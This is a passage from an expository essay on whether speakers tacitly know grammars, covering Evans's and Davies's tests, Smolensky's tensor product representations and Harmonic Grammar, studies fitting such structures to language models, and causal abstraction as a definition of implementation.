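Evans therefore treated the axioms as descriptions of dispositions. The disposition for "a" is a disposition to judge, on hearing "a" with any predicate one understands, that the sentence is true if and only if John has the property the predicate expresses. Evans took a disposition to be an underlying state that causes these judgements, not just a pattern in them. The list theory then requires 100 such states. The compositional theory requires 20, with two involved in each sentence and each involved in ten sentences. Evans thought that neurophysiology could eventually decide between the theories, and that patterns of learning and loss could provide strong evidence before then.

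| | List | Compositional | Folded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that go with a single word's axiom | no such axiom | 10 | 10 |
| Separate losses needed to wipe out one name | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Single loss that wipes out all 100 sentences | none | the rule of combination | none |
| New axioms needed for an eleventh name | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that, after a stroke, a speaker no longer understands any sentence containing "a" but still understands the other 90. On the list theory, ten separate losses must have coincided. If ten sentences were lost at random, the chance that they would be exactly the ten containing some single name or predicate is about 1 in 866 billion. On the other two theories, one loss explains all ten. Losing both "a" and "F" should remove 19 sentences, not 20, because "Fa" contains both words.

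The list theory also differs from the others in what it predicts about learning. A learner who has met "a" with every predicate and "F" with every name has met 19 sentences. On the list theory, the learner must be taught each of the other 81 separately, whereas on the other theories the learner should understand them straight away.

Wright agreed that such findings would be significant, but asked why they should favour the compositional theory. One could keep the list and add causal claims, for example that a single neural state contributes to understanding every sentence with "a". The list and these claims together would predict the same losses without any axiom about what "a" refers to. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), the philosopher Alexander Miller replied that a theory which has to yield the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms appear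 to be about. Another reply is that the list is available only because the language is finite. English has no complete list of sentences, and Wright points out that we don't understand how anyone could build a computer whose program contains infinitely many independent pieces of information. A finite set of rules would have to generate the list, and we could ask Quine's question about those rules.

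### The five per cent difference

Wright also noticed that Evans speaks of twenty states, although the compositional theory has 21 axioms. The dispositions for names and predicates already enable a speaker to combine them, so the rule of combination is redundant. Evans's disposition for "F" is almost exactly what the folded theory's axiom for "F" describes. On both theories, losing a word has the same effect. On the compositional theory, somebody could in principle lose the rule of combination and keep all the words, which is impossible on the folded theory. But speakers of this language can show that they understand a word only by understanding a sentence, so an observer could not tell this loss from the loss of everything.

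In 1987 the philosopher Martin Davies argued that a difference of one axiom in twenty can matter, because the two theories predict different patterns of revision. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* discusses his argument. Suppose people start using these sentences to talk about the past, so that "Fa" comes to mean that John was bald. A speaker with the compositional structure can revise the rule of combination, which changes all 100 sentences together, whereas a speaker with the folded structure has to revise ten predicates one by one, and may for a while use some in the new way and some in the old.

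Revision also distinguishes the two kinds of speaker in a case where loss does not. Davies imagined a speaker who has only the list and stores it in a grid of ten rows and ten columns. Each cell needs two nutrients to keep its memory. Each row has its own supply line for one nutrient, and each column has its own line for the other, so a blocked line wipes out exactly the sentences containing one name or one predicate. The loss looks compositional, although the entries are independent. Davies's explanation was that the supply lines are not sensitive to the information in the cells. If this speaker learns that "a" now refers to Harry and corrects the entry for "Fa", the other nine entries for "a" stay as they were, whereas in a speaker with a single state for "a" they would change too.

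*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that this settles the matter, since an equally irrelevant mechanism might also produce the right pattern of revision. The doubt seems fair as long as the evidence comes only from behaviour. A better test would be to change the supposed state for "a" directly and see whether all ten sentences changed with it.

In *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, Peacocke (1986) placed claims of this kind between Marr's top level and the level of algorithms, and called the new level 1.5. A description at level 1.5 specifies which information a mechanism draws on, but not the steps by which it uses that information. For Evans's language, the top level covers only the pairing of sentences with meanings, which all three theories share. At level 1.5, the compositional theory adds that a single state, which carries the information that "a" refers to John,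 helps the speaker understand all ten sentences containing "a". It leaves open whether the speaker looks up the name first, the predicate first or both at once.

Collins describes information at this level as neither merely physical nor strictly represented, so the speaker's head need not contain an explicit statement of the axiom. Rattan (2002), in *Tacit knowledge of grammar*, defends Peacocke and Davies's approach as a "non-cognitivist" one. The approach treats a grammar as psychologically real, but not as something speakers know the way they know facts.

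Wright prefers a looser link between a theory and neural states. To explain how pigeons find their way home, Wright suggests first writing a program that would guide a device home using the cues a pigeon can sense, and then finding out how pigeons embody it. Wright sees no reason why each axiom of such a theory must have its own neural state. If the states for several words overlap, damage to one will affect the others, so the pattern of loss that Evans predicted may not appear even in a speaker who uses the compositional theory.

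### What a grammar is about

Evans, Davies and Peacocke all take the theory to describe something in the speaker. Some philosophers deny this, and those who accept it disagree about what the theory describes. In Georges Rey's view, linguists study computations over mental representations of noun phrases, phonemes and the like, just as vision scientists study representations of colours whether or not colours are real. Rey holds that noun phrases, like Zeus and unicorns, do not exist, but that speakers still have mental states about them.

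Adger (2021), in *What are Linguistic Representations?*, replies that when linguists in Chomsky's tradition speak of a representation, they usually mean a structure. Two hydrogen atoms bonded to an oxygen atom make up water rather than being "about" it. Similarly, Adger argues, a noun phrase is part of what makes up a mind when it processes a sentence, described without the physiology, which nobody yet understands. This comes close to treating a noun phrase as a high-level state that many different brain states could realise.

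Adger illustrates the point with "Which woman did you wonder when left?", which English speakers reject. Hearers match the sounds to stored words, but their grammar cannot build a permissible structure from those words in that order. The structure would have to link "which woman" to the subject position of "left" across a clause boundary, but "when" already occupies the edge of that clause. This failure explains the judgement without reference to any state that is about a noun phrase.

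Rey objects that brains respond only to local physical properties, and being a noun phrase isn't one of them. Something has to connect the sounds with the grammar, and Rey thinks this requires intentional states. Adger proposes transduction instead, in which a physical signal produces a computational state through physical principles alone. The main evidence comes from premature babies, whose language areas responded strongly to the slight acoustic difference between [b] and [g] but not to the much larger one between male and female voices. This supports an inborn sensitivity to a contrast between speech sounds, but it is much weaker evidence that transduction can account for noun phrases, and Adger acknowledges that much less is known about syntax. Adger doesn't explain which of the many possible abstractions from a brain state should count as its grammar. Closure, together with tests like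 those of Evans and Davies, would at least narrow the choice.

In *The “Linguistic Conception” of Grammars*, Devitt argues that a grammar describes linguistic expressions, not the speaker. These expressions are physical things, such as sounds and marks on paper, that form a system of symbols. A grammar would be like a description of a spider's web, which we can give without describing the spider's nervous system. Quine's question then largely disappears, because the better Danish grammar is the one that better describes English expressions, whatever goes on inside the boys.

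It is hard to explain how a string of sounds comes to have one structure and not another. Adger recounts that Chomsky broke with earlier linguists in the 1950s partly because nobody can find the structure of a sentence by dividing up the physical utterance and classifying the pieces. If the brackets in "[the keys [to the cabinet]]" aren't in the sound, the obvious place to look for them is in how speakers use and understand the phrase, which leads back to psychology. Slezak, in *Linguistic Explanation and ‘Psychological Reality’*, says that Devitt attributes to Chomsky an intentional view of representation that Chomsky has explicitly rejected. If Slezak is right, Devitt's attack on the idea that speakers represent rules counts against Rey's reading but barely against Adger's.

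Collins approaches the problem through what Chomsky calls the "Galilean style" of explanation, in which scientists separate a complicated event into a simple mathematical core and local disturbances, then combine the two to explain it. For example, the period of an ideal pendulum is 2π√(l/g), where l is the length of the rod and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula assumes a rod with no mass, and real pendulums depart from it because of friction and air. Collins points out that an ideal pendulum is still a pendulum, whereas abstracting from everything except a speaker's grammar leaves only one component of the speaker.

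Nested clauses show what this abstraction can achieve. Most people struggle with "The pipes the unlicensed plumber the new janitor reluctantly assisted tried to repair burst". One could add a limit on nesting to the grammar, but that would make the rule more complicated without explaining anything more about the easy cases. Collins favours a proposal by Janet Fodor and colleagues that the difficulty comes from the rhythm of speech. "The rusty old ceiling pipes the plumber my dad trained fixed continue to leak now and then" has just as much nesting, but it is easier because it falls into three balanced parts. If the grammar itself set the limit, rhythm should make no difference.

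Collins applies the same reasoning to computation. Alan Turing observed that we treat a light switch as either on or off, although it passes through positions in between. For Collins, a computational theory can likewise be true of speakers because we need it to explain what they do, even if nobody can identify the computational states independently of the theory. This idea is related to what Daniel Dennett called real patterns. The policy is reasonable when the mechanism is unknown, but it helps less if two grammars explain the data equally well. Relying on it alone is also harder to justify for an artificial network, whose mechanism researchers can inspect.

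### How closely the rules must match the processing

If a grammar does describe a mechanism, the two match most closely when each rule is a step in processing. Psychologists tested this idea in the 1960s. In the grammars of the time, separate operations, called transformations, produced passives, negatives and questions. George Miller and others reasoned that if people carry out these operations, sentences that need more of them should be harder to process. This became known as the derivational theory of complexity.

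Early results were encouraging. Harris Savin and Ellen Perchonock (1965) had people listen to a sentence followed by a list of unrelated words and then recall both. People recalled fewer of the words after a passive or a question than after a simple active sentence, as if each operation took up room in memory. But in *The Psychology of Language* (1974), Jerry Fodor, Thomas Bever and Merrill Garrett reviewed many results that did not fit. The grammars derived "the tall boy" from "the boy who is tall" by extra operations, and they derived "The boy was hit" by deleting "by someone" from a longer passive. Yet neither shorter version was harder to process than the longer one. Fodor, Bever and Garrett concluded that there was good evidence for the structures that the grammars assigned, but not for the operations.

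These experiments tested the grammars only together with assumptions about the machine, chiefly that people perform the operations one at a time and that each adds to the load. In *The Grammatical Basis of Linguistic Performance* (1984), Robert Berwick and Amy Weinberg pointed out that a machine that performs several operations at once need not take longer to perform more of them. Linguists also revised the grammars, and many later ones build "the tall boy" directly. The theory's failure therefore refuted a particular combination of grammar and machine. Counting steps would be even less informative in a standard transformer, because each word passes through the same number of layers however complicated the sentence is.

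A weaker proposal is that speakers store the rules and consult them, without taking one step per rule. In *How Are Grammars Represented?* (1983), Edward Stabler argued that the evidence about how people understand and acquire language does not show that a stored grammar governs their processing as a program governs a computer. A computer can add by following a program in its memory, but a simple calculator can have circuits that conform to the same rules of addition without any stored program. In *On levels* (1983), a comment on Stabler's paper, Morton concluded more generally that a higher-level specification never entails a particular lower-level one.

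A system may represent a sentence's tree explicitly without explicitly representing the rules of the grammar. *Psychological and Computational Models of Sentence Processing* argues that people build representations of a sentence's structure as they understand it, but that there is little or no evidence that they also represent the syntactic principles. In a trained network, the corresponding distinction is between the activations, which change with each sentence, and the weights, which do not.

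Berwick and Weinberg loosened the link further with the idea of a covering grammar. A parser, the mechanism that works out the structure of a sentence, may use a grammar that suits it better than the linguist's. One grammar covers another if both generate the same sentences and a fixed translation turns derivations in the first into derivations in the second. The two small grammars from earlier provide an example, here with labels for their rules:

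```
First grammar                  Second grammar
1  S     →  NP[n] VP[n]        a  S     →  Det N[n] R[n]
2  NP[n] →  Det N[n]           b  R[n]  →  P Det N[m] R[n]
3  NP[n] →  Det N[n] PP        c  R[n]  →  V[n] T
4  PP    →  P NP[m]            d  T     →  P Det N[m]
5  VP[n] →  V[n] PP            e  T     →  P Det N[m] T

Translation:   a ⇒ 1    b ⇒ 3 4    c ⇒ 2 5    d ⇒ 4 2    e ⇒ 4 3
```

If we always expand the leftmost symbol, the second grammar derives "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" by rules a, b, c, d. The translation turns this into 1, 3, 4, 2, 5, 4, 2, which is how the first grammar derives the same sentence. The same is true of every other sentence of the language, so a mechanism that follows the second grammar, and remembers little more than the subject's number, can supply the first grammar's trees.

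Covering requires more than weak equivalence. A grammar that assigns only one structure to "The shooting of the soldiers scared the tourists" cannot cover a grammar that assigns two, because no translation can recover both from one derivation. But if covering is enough for realising a grammar, each Danish boy may realise both of the grammars in Quine's example. Balcarras (2023), in *Functionalism and tacit knowledge of grammar*, argues that on a standard computational account no speaker has just one grammar. A natural way to tighten the condition is to require that the system use the translated structure. A speaker who replaces "the keys to the cabinet" with "they" treats the phrase as a unit, as the first grammar does. A device that only chooses between "is" and "are" does not need such a unit, so the unit might appear only in the linguist's translation and play no part in how the device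 operates.

Covering still involves two grammars, one for the linguist and one for the parser. Shevaun Lewis and Colin Phillips, in *Aligning Grammatical Theories and Language Processing Models* (2015), argued that most of the evidence is consistent with a single system. On this view, the grammar is a high-level description of the same mechanism that processing models describe in more detail. *Theoretical validity and psychological reality of the grammatical code* similarly holds that the grammar expresses constraints on the design of the systems that use language, and that these constraints apply across different computational procedures.

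The main difficulty for this view is that people's immediate reactions sometimes conflict with the grammar, as when a plural attractor hides an agreement error. Lewis and Phillips attribute such lapses to the system's limited resources rather than to a parser that follows a different rule. The asymmetry between singular and plural subjects supports them in this case, since a parser that simply matched the verb to the nearest noun would make as many errors with one as with the other. The errors look more like those of a system that follows the agreement rule but sometimes retrieves the wrong noun from memory.

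## How activation vectors can encode grammatical structure

An activation vector is a list of numbers, without the explicit branches and labels of a tree. The simplest way to encode a phrase is to add up the vectors for its words, but this loses the structure. "Cabinet key" and "key cabinet" have the same total, although one is a key and the other is a cabinet. A network that held only the total would have no information about which noun was the head, and so no basis for making the verb agree. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

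In the late 1980s, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution known as the tensor product representation. It divides a structure into fillers, such as words, and roles, such as positions in a tree. Every filler and every role has a vector. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies each number in the first vector by each number in the second, which gives a table called their outer product or tensor product (written ⊗). The tables for all the words are then added together:

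```
T  =  f₁ ⊗ r₁  +  f₂ ⊗ r₂  +  ...
```

### Two words in four numbers

Here is "cabinet key", with made-up vectors of two numbers each:

```
fillers:   cabinet = (1, 3)         key   = (2, 1)
roles:     left    = (0.6, 0.8)     right = (0.8, −0.6)

cabinet ⊗ left       key ⊗ right        cabinet key
  0.6   0.8           1.6  −1.2          2.2  −0.4
  1.8   2.4     +     0.8  −0.6     =    2.6   1.8
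```

The four numbers on the right, written in a row, form a vector like one a network might contain. Each number combines contributions from both words. The same steps for "key cabinet" give 2, 1, 3 and −1, so the two phrases now have different vectors.

To recover the word in a given position, we multiply each row of the table by the vector for that role and add up the results:

```
left:    2.2 × 0.6 + (−0.4) × 0.8    = 1
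         2.6 × 0.6 +   1.8  × 0.8    = 3      (1, 3) is "cabinet"

right:   2.2 × 0.8 + (−0.4) × (−0.6) = 2
         2.6 × 0.8 +   1.8  × (−0.6) = 1      (2, 1) is "key"
```

This works because the role vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal (at right angles). Their dot product is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0, so the word in the other position contributes nothing.

Now let the vector for the right-hand role be (0, 1). Its product with the left-hand role is 0.8, and that proportion of each word leaks into the other's position:

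```
left:    cabinet + 0.8 × key      =  (2.6, 3.8)
right:   key     + 0.8 × cabinet  =  (2.8, 3.4)
```

Both results are closer to "cabinet" than to "key", so a network that read the right-hand position this way would identify the wrong noun as the head.

The information can still be recovered, however. Zhang and McCoy (2026) explain in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that exact recovery is possible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Each role then has an unbinding vector, whose dot product with that role's vector is 1 and with every other role vector is 0. For the right-hand role, the unbinding vector is (−1.33, 1), which recovers "key" exactly. It is 1.67 times as long as the role vectors, so it can magnify noise in the activations. Two dimensions allow only two linearly independent role vectors,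 so exact recovery is not generally possible with a third role.

### Whole trees

Phrases inside phrases need roles for deeper positions. In *Subsymbolic Computation Theory for the Human Intuitive Processor*, Smolensky builds these roles by binding the two basic roles to each other, so that the left branch of the right branch has the role left ⊗ right. Each further level doubles the length of the role vector. A tree with two branches at every node and six levels below the root has 127 positions. Storing any of fifty independent symbols at each position would take 50 × 127 = 6,350 numbers, while GPT-2 Small's activation vector at each word has 768. To hold trees of this size in one such vector, a network would have to let the symbols or the roles overlap, which would cause some leakage.

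In return, a network can operate on a whole tree at once. Suppose we multiply the original table for "cabinet key", with orthogonal roles, by this one:

```
 0.96    0.28
 0.28   −0.96
```

The result is the table for "key cabinet", and we never had to extract either word. Smolensky shows that one multiplication of this kind can swap the branches at every node of a tree, whereas a conventional program would visit the nodes one by one. The diagram for closure commutes here, since swapping the branches and then encoding the tree gives the same result as encoding it and then multiplying. But the multiplication has no stages that match the program's steps. Smolensky (2012), in *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, concludes that such a network computes a function over symbols without following any algorithm over symbols. In Marr's terms, the symbols appear in the description of what the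 network computes, but the algorithm it uses is arithmetic.

### Rules as approximations

Symbolic descriptions are seldom as exact as in this example. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argued that symbolic rules usually describe a network's behaviour only approximately, and that exact laws hold only of its activations. (Connectionism is the study of the mind using neural networks.) His claim covers what he called intuitive processing, which includes fluent speech but not deliberately following instructions. He denied that we can give a "complete, formal, and precise" account of such processing in terms of the concepts people consciously use.

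Smolensky illustrated the thesis with a small network that answers questions about an electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. Some units stand for features of the circuit, such as an increase in current, and others stand for combinations of features that the laws of physics allow. Each connection acts as a soft constraint, which other constraints can outweigh. If the problem is well posed and the network has unlimited time, it provably reaches the answer that obeys Ohm's law, even though the law is not written down anywhere in the network. With less time it makes more mistakes. If the information is contradictory, it satisfies as many constraints as it can, whereas a system that applied strict logical rules could deduce anything.

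Smolensky compared the relation between symbolic rules and networks to that between Newton's laws and quantum mechanics. If quantum mechanics is right, Newton's laws are not exactly true, but they follow from it as very good approximations for heavy, slow-moving bodies. Physicists still use them to explain most everyday events because they rarely have an explanation in terms of particles. Symbolic rules would likewise follow from the laws of a network in certain limits, such as unlimited time, unlimited units or no overlap between stored vectors. In the phrase "cabinet key", for example, it is exactly true that the right-hand position holds "key" if the roles are orthogonal. If they overlap by less than 0.5, the recovered vector is distorted but still closer to "key" than to "cabinet", so the symbolic description gives the right word, whereas above 0.5 it gives the wrong one.

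This also suggests how competence and performance might be related. The grammar would describe the state the network settles into under ideal conditions, and performance would be the state it reaches in the time available.

### Whether the symbols exist

The philosopher Stephen Stich, in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, drew a more radical conclusion from Smolensky's thesis. In the eighteenth century, Lavoisier explained heat as a fluid called caloric, and for many years the theory made increasingly accurate predictions. Once physicists could explain heat better by the motion of molecules, they concluded that caloric did not exist. But a theory can be wrong about things that do exist. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were wrong about the planets, and nobody inferred that there were no planets. If symbolic rules are only approximately true, symbols might be like the planets,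 which exist but were misdescribed, or like caloric, which does not exist.

Stich admitted that there is no agreed test and that the answer is a judgement call. The symbols of traditional theories are discrete items that one can add, remove and rearrange. According to such a theory, someone who goes from believing that A touched B to believing the opposite adds a "not" to one stored structure. Retraining a network to give the opposite answer changes weights throughout the network, and usually no identifiable part stood for the old belief. Stich thought this difference was as deep as the one between a fluid and molecular motion, and concluded that mental symbols do not exist wherever network models prove superior.

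The tensor product representation weakens this argument. In "cabinet key", the word "key" affects all four numbers, yet we can subtract key ⊗ right and add another noun in the same role without changing "cabinet". So a symbol can be spread over many units and still be replaced separately. But this applies to the activations that encode the current phrase, whereas Stich's examples concern beliefs stored in the weights. A network might well have such symbols in its activations without having anything like a stored sentence in its weights.

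Smolensky replied that the theory of molecular motion got rid of caloric but kept the laws of thermodynamics and explained why they hold. Symbols might survive in a similar way, as more abstract things than people had supposed. The philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine objected in a commentary on Smolensky's article that this position was unstable. They argued that if a network contains no structured symbols for rules to act on, a symbolic theory gets at most the inputs and outputs right, and its explanation of them is "fantasy". Smolensky answered that a word's activation pattern is nearly the same in different contexts, so it can function almost as an identical symbol would. One can test this claim in a given network.

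In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that people who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John" because thoughts have parts that can be recombined. They claimed that a network could guarantee this ability only by implementing a symbol system, in which case the symbolic theory would describe the psychology and the network would just be its hardware. Smolensky agreed that structure matters but rejected this conclusion. For Smolensky, implementation requires the higher-level rules to hold exactly, as they do when a computer runs a Lisp program, so much of the disagreement is about how closely the symbolic rules match the network's behaviour.

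In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin added an objection to tensor products. A written phrase physically contains its words, but no part of the four numbers above is the word "key". They argued that a word cannot cause anything if it isn't there.

### Grammar as a sum of penalties

If a network satisfies soft constraints, perhaps a grammar can consist of them too. In Harmonic Grammar, which Smolensky developed with Géraldine Legendre and Yoshiro Miyata, each constraint has a weight w, and a structure pays that amount for each of its v violations. The total, with a minus sign, is the structure's harmony:

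```
H  =  −(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + ...)
```

The grammatical structure is the candidate with the highest harmony. Agreement, for example, is expressed as a penalty on a pair of bindings. In Smolensky's example "Frodo live", combining a singular subject with a plural verb lowers harmony. One can build this penalty into a network by changing the connections between the units that encode the subject and those that encode the verb, so that any activation vector containing both bindings has lower harmony.

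The network's harmony is a quantity calculated from its activations and weights. In networks whose connections have the same strength in both directions, ordinary updating of the units raises harmony until no small change can raise it further. Such a network searches for a well-formed structure without deriving it step by step. Smolensky reports a theorem that any language generated by rewriting rules can also be specified as the set of structures with the highest harmony. The theorem also applies to the small grammar of keys and cabinets.

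The states with the highest harmony may not encode trees. They can be blends that compromise between conflicting constraints, in which one position holds, say, half of one symbol minus a tenth of another. Smolensky therefore adds a second process that pulls the network towards states that do encode trees. This process, rather than the constraints, makes the final output discrete.

Optimality Theory, which Alan Prince and Smolensky introduced in the early 1990s, replaces the weights with a ranking. Languages have the same constraints but differ in their ranking. The ranking is strict, so a candidate that does worse on one constraint cannot make up for it by doing better on any number of lower ones.

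English word order provides an invented but realistic case in which weights and rankings come apart. Let ADJACENT require the object to follow the verb directly. Let EARLY count one violation for each word between the verb and the phrase "on the table". With weights of 5 and 1, the results are:

| Candidate | ADJACENT (weight 5) | EARLY (weight 1) | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| She put the keys on the table | 0 | 2 | −2 (wins) |
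| She put on the table the keys | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| She put the keys to the cabinet and the desk on the table | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| She put on the table the keys to the cabinet and the desk | 1 | 0 | −5 (wins) |

The short object stays beside the verb. The longer object moves to the end, because eight small violations outweigh one large one. If ADJACENT strictly outranks EARLY, the object stays beside the verb however long it is. With the opposite ranking, even "the keys" must move. English speakers tend to postpone long objects, but neither ranking makes the object's position depend on its length. An Optimality Theorist could add a constraint against long objects in the middle of a sentence, but would have to specify the length at which it applies.

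Strict ranking is a special case of weighting, in which each weight exceeds the largest possible total penalty from all the lower constraints. If no constraint can have more than nine violations, weights of 100, 10 and 1 are enough to rank three constraints, for the same reason that we can compare three-digit numbers one digit at a time from the left. In the table, raising the weight of ADJACENT to 9 would keep objects of up to eight words in place. But English objects have no maximum length, so no finite weight would keep all of them in place. Soft constraints don't require such widely spaced weights, so if human languages do rank constraints strictly, that needs a separate explanation.

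### Looking for tensor products in trained networks

Smolensky designed his tensor products by hand. McCoy, Linzen, Dunbar and Smolensky asked whether ordinary training also produces them. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018), they fitted sums of outer products to the vectors of recurrent networks that had learned to encode and reproduce artificial sequences. The fit was very close, but they warned that the tasks then used to train networks on sentences might not produce robust structure. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019), Soulos, McCoy and colleagues used a second network to learn the roles instead of specifying them in advance. They studied a network trained on SCAN, a task that involves translating simple commands into sequences of actions. When they edited the network's vectors according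 to the learned roles, its output changed as predicted.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to large language models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They chose a set of fillers and roles, then trained a small model to find vectors for them. The model was trained so that the outer products of these vectors, after a linear transformation, matched the network's own vectors as closely as possible. They then replaced the originals with these approximations and checked whether the network still produced the right output.

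This method can fail, so its successes are informative. For recurrent networks that reverse lists of letters, roles that count positions from both ends gave at least 99.98% accuracy in all ten networks. Roles that count only from the left did poorly, although they are a sensible way to label a list. Having more roles did not guarantee success either, since a scheme with 729 roles based on neighbouring letters always did worse than the two-ended scheme with 21.

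McCoy and colleagues examined the vector that seven language models produce at the full stop, where information about the whole sentence is available. A separately trained decoder could often reconstruct the sentence word for word from this vector. For sentences with varied syntax, roles based on each word's distance from both ends of the sentence approximated the vector much better than roles based on syntactic position. The vector at the full stop therefore seems to encode mainly the order of the words. This doesn't show what a model uses earlier in the sentence, when it has to choose a verb.

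The researchers then studied one of the models, GPT-OSS, while it did arithmetic, logic, coding and three tasks with English sentences: making them passive, putting them into the present tense and turning them into questions. They replaced the input's vectors at every layer. The best roles combined two positions, such as the position of the subject noun and the position of the word whose vector carries information about it. With these roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's accuracy on every task.

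They also edited single bindings. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" in its role as the object's adjective and added it as the subject's adjective. The model then usually responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the present-tense task, such edits succeeded 98% of the time for adjectives, 96% for relative clauses and 89% for prepositional phrases. Moving a relative clause could require its verb to change from singular to plural. Edits worked well when they followed sentence structure but mostly failed when they followed only word order. These results are hard to reconcile with Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that the parts of a tensor product can have no effects.

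McCoy and colleagues checked whether a word's vectors for different roles are related. They withheld some combinations of word and role when fitting their approximations, and then tested the approximations on those combinations. On every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic, the approximations did better than they could have done if the vectors were unrelated. A word's contribution must therefore have something in common across roles, as Smolensky's answer to Antony and Levine requires. However, GPT-OSS's training data may have included these combinations. Earlier studies found that networks whose training data included "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop systematic vectors only for combinations in their training data. If so, the networks would lack the guarantee that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded.

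McCoy and colleagues interpret their findings as support for Smolensky's view that networks are approximately symbolic. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. They also cite a result from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, where the decoder reconstructed 71% of the complex sentences from the model's own vectors and 96% from the tensor product approximations, even though it was trained only on the model's vectors. They infer that the model imperfectly realises a structure that the approximations realise exactly. This is plausible, but the approximations are calculated from the words of the sentence, so they can restore words that the model's vector has partly lost. Errors in the fitted vectors may also explain some of the failed edits. The evidence counts against Stich's conclusion, at least for these tasks, more clearly than it settles whether Smolensky or Fodor and Pylyshyn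 are right.

Zhang and McCoy measured how well tensor products with roles for subject, verb and object describe models' activations. For sentences such as "The actor will see the chef", the tensor products accounted for over 90% of the variation in models trained to represent texts as single vectors, and over 60% in three language models. The remaining variation could be noise or information that the three roles leave out.

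A good fit also does not establish which roles a network uses, because a scheme that makes more distinctions can match one that makes fewer by giving several roles the same vector. In the first of the two small grammars from earlier, the verb always has the same position in the tree. In the second, each prepositional phrase in the subject pushes the verb one level deeper. The second grammar's positions therefore make all the distinctions that the first's do, and more. If every position has its own freely chosen vector, the second grammar's roles can always fit at least as well, even when the network is organised like the first. To find evidence for the first grammar, one would have to remove distinctions until the fit got worse. McCoy and colleagues leave this step to future work, since they wanted to find out whether any tensor product fits.

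## Causal abstraction as a definition of implementation

A state map can fit everything a network does and still misdescribe how the network does it. Imagine a network that stores the subject's number twice, in two activations u and v. Each is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The verb depends on u, and nothing depends on v. Because u and v always agree, a map that takes the subject's number from v gives the right label for every sentence and predicts every verb correctly. The mistake shows only when somebody overwrites an activation while the network is processing "The keys to the cabinet":

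```
no change:               u = +1   v = +1    are
after setting v to −1:   u = +1   v = −1    are
after setting u to −1:   u = −1   v = +1    is
```

If v determined the verb, the second line would end in "is" and the third in "are". *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents a simple network of this kind, in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. A claim that a system implements a computation is therefore a claim about what would happen if the system's parts had other values. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) turns this idea into a definition.

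### Interventions at two levels

The definition compares two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function, called its mechanism, that determines its value from the values of other variables. Running the model means setting the inputs and computing the remaining values in order. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism. In the simplest case, the replacement is a constant, so the variable keeps the same value even when the variables it usually depends on change.

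Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike in being same or different. Two triangles followed by two squares should get a "yes", and so should two different shapes followed by two other different shapes. Two triangles followed by two different shapes should get a "no". Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but pigeons have not managed it. An obvious procedure is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the results:

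```
A1    A2      A3    A4      inputs, each 0 or 1
  \  /          \  /
   B1            B2         B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0
     \          /           B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, otherwise 0
      \        /
          C                 C  = 1 if B1 = B2, otherwise 0
```

On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair differs and the second doesn't, so B1 = 0, B2 = 1 and C = 0. If we intervene to hold B2 at 0, C becomes 1, and A3 and A4 no longer affect C.

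Now let H be a high-level model such as this circuit, and L a low-level one such as a neural network. The state map τ turns a full set of low-level values into high-level values. A second map, ω (omega), turns interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every low-level intervention i that has a high-level counterpart,

```
τ(Run(L_i))  =  Run(H_ω(i))
```

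Here L_i is the low-level model after intervention i, and Run gives the values of all its variables. The equation means that intervening on the network, running it and summarising the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding intervention on the circuit and running that. It has the same form as closure, with an intervention in place of the next word. Doing nothing also counts as an intervention, so an exact transformation must also fit the system's behaviour without intervention. The map based on v fits that behaviour but fails the rest of the test.

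### Giving each high-level variable its own part

The equation alone does not tie B1 or B2 to any particular part of the network. Constructive abstraction requires each high-level variable to have its own set of low-level variables, which does not overlap with any other variable's set, and a map from the values of that set to the values of the variable. Together, these maps determine τ and ω.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, prove that any such grouping breaks down into three steps. The first ignores some low-level variables, the second merges others into larger variables, and the third merges some values of those larger variables. The third step produces equivalence classes like those of a state map, but separately for each part of the system.

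Geiger, Harding and Icard show all three steps in a small network built by hand. Write R(n) for the function that leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0:

```
h1 = R(x1 − x2)     k1 = R(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)
h2 = R(x2 − x1)     k2 = R(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
h3 = R(x3 − x4)     k3 = R(h1 + h2)
h4 = R(x4 − x3)     k4 = R(h3 + h4)

y  = R(k1 + k2 − 0.99 k3 − 0.99 k4)
```

The inputs x1 to x4 correspond to A1 to A4. B1 corresponds to h1 and h2 together, with the value 1 if they are equal and 0 if they are not. B2 corresponds to h3 and h4 in the same way. C is 1 if y is 0, and 0 if y is positive. The four units k1 to k4 have no counterpart in the circuit. Here are the values for three inputs:

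| Input | h1, h2, h3, h4 | k1, k2, k3, k4 | y | B1, B2, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
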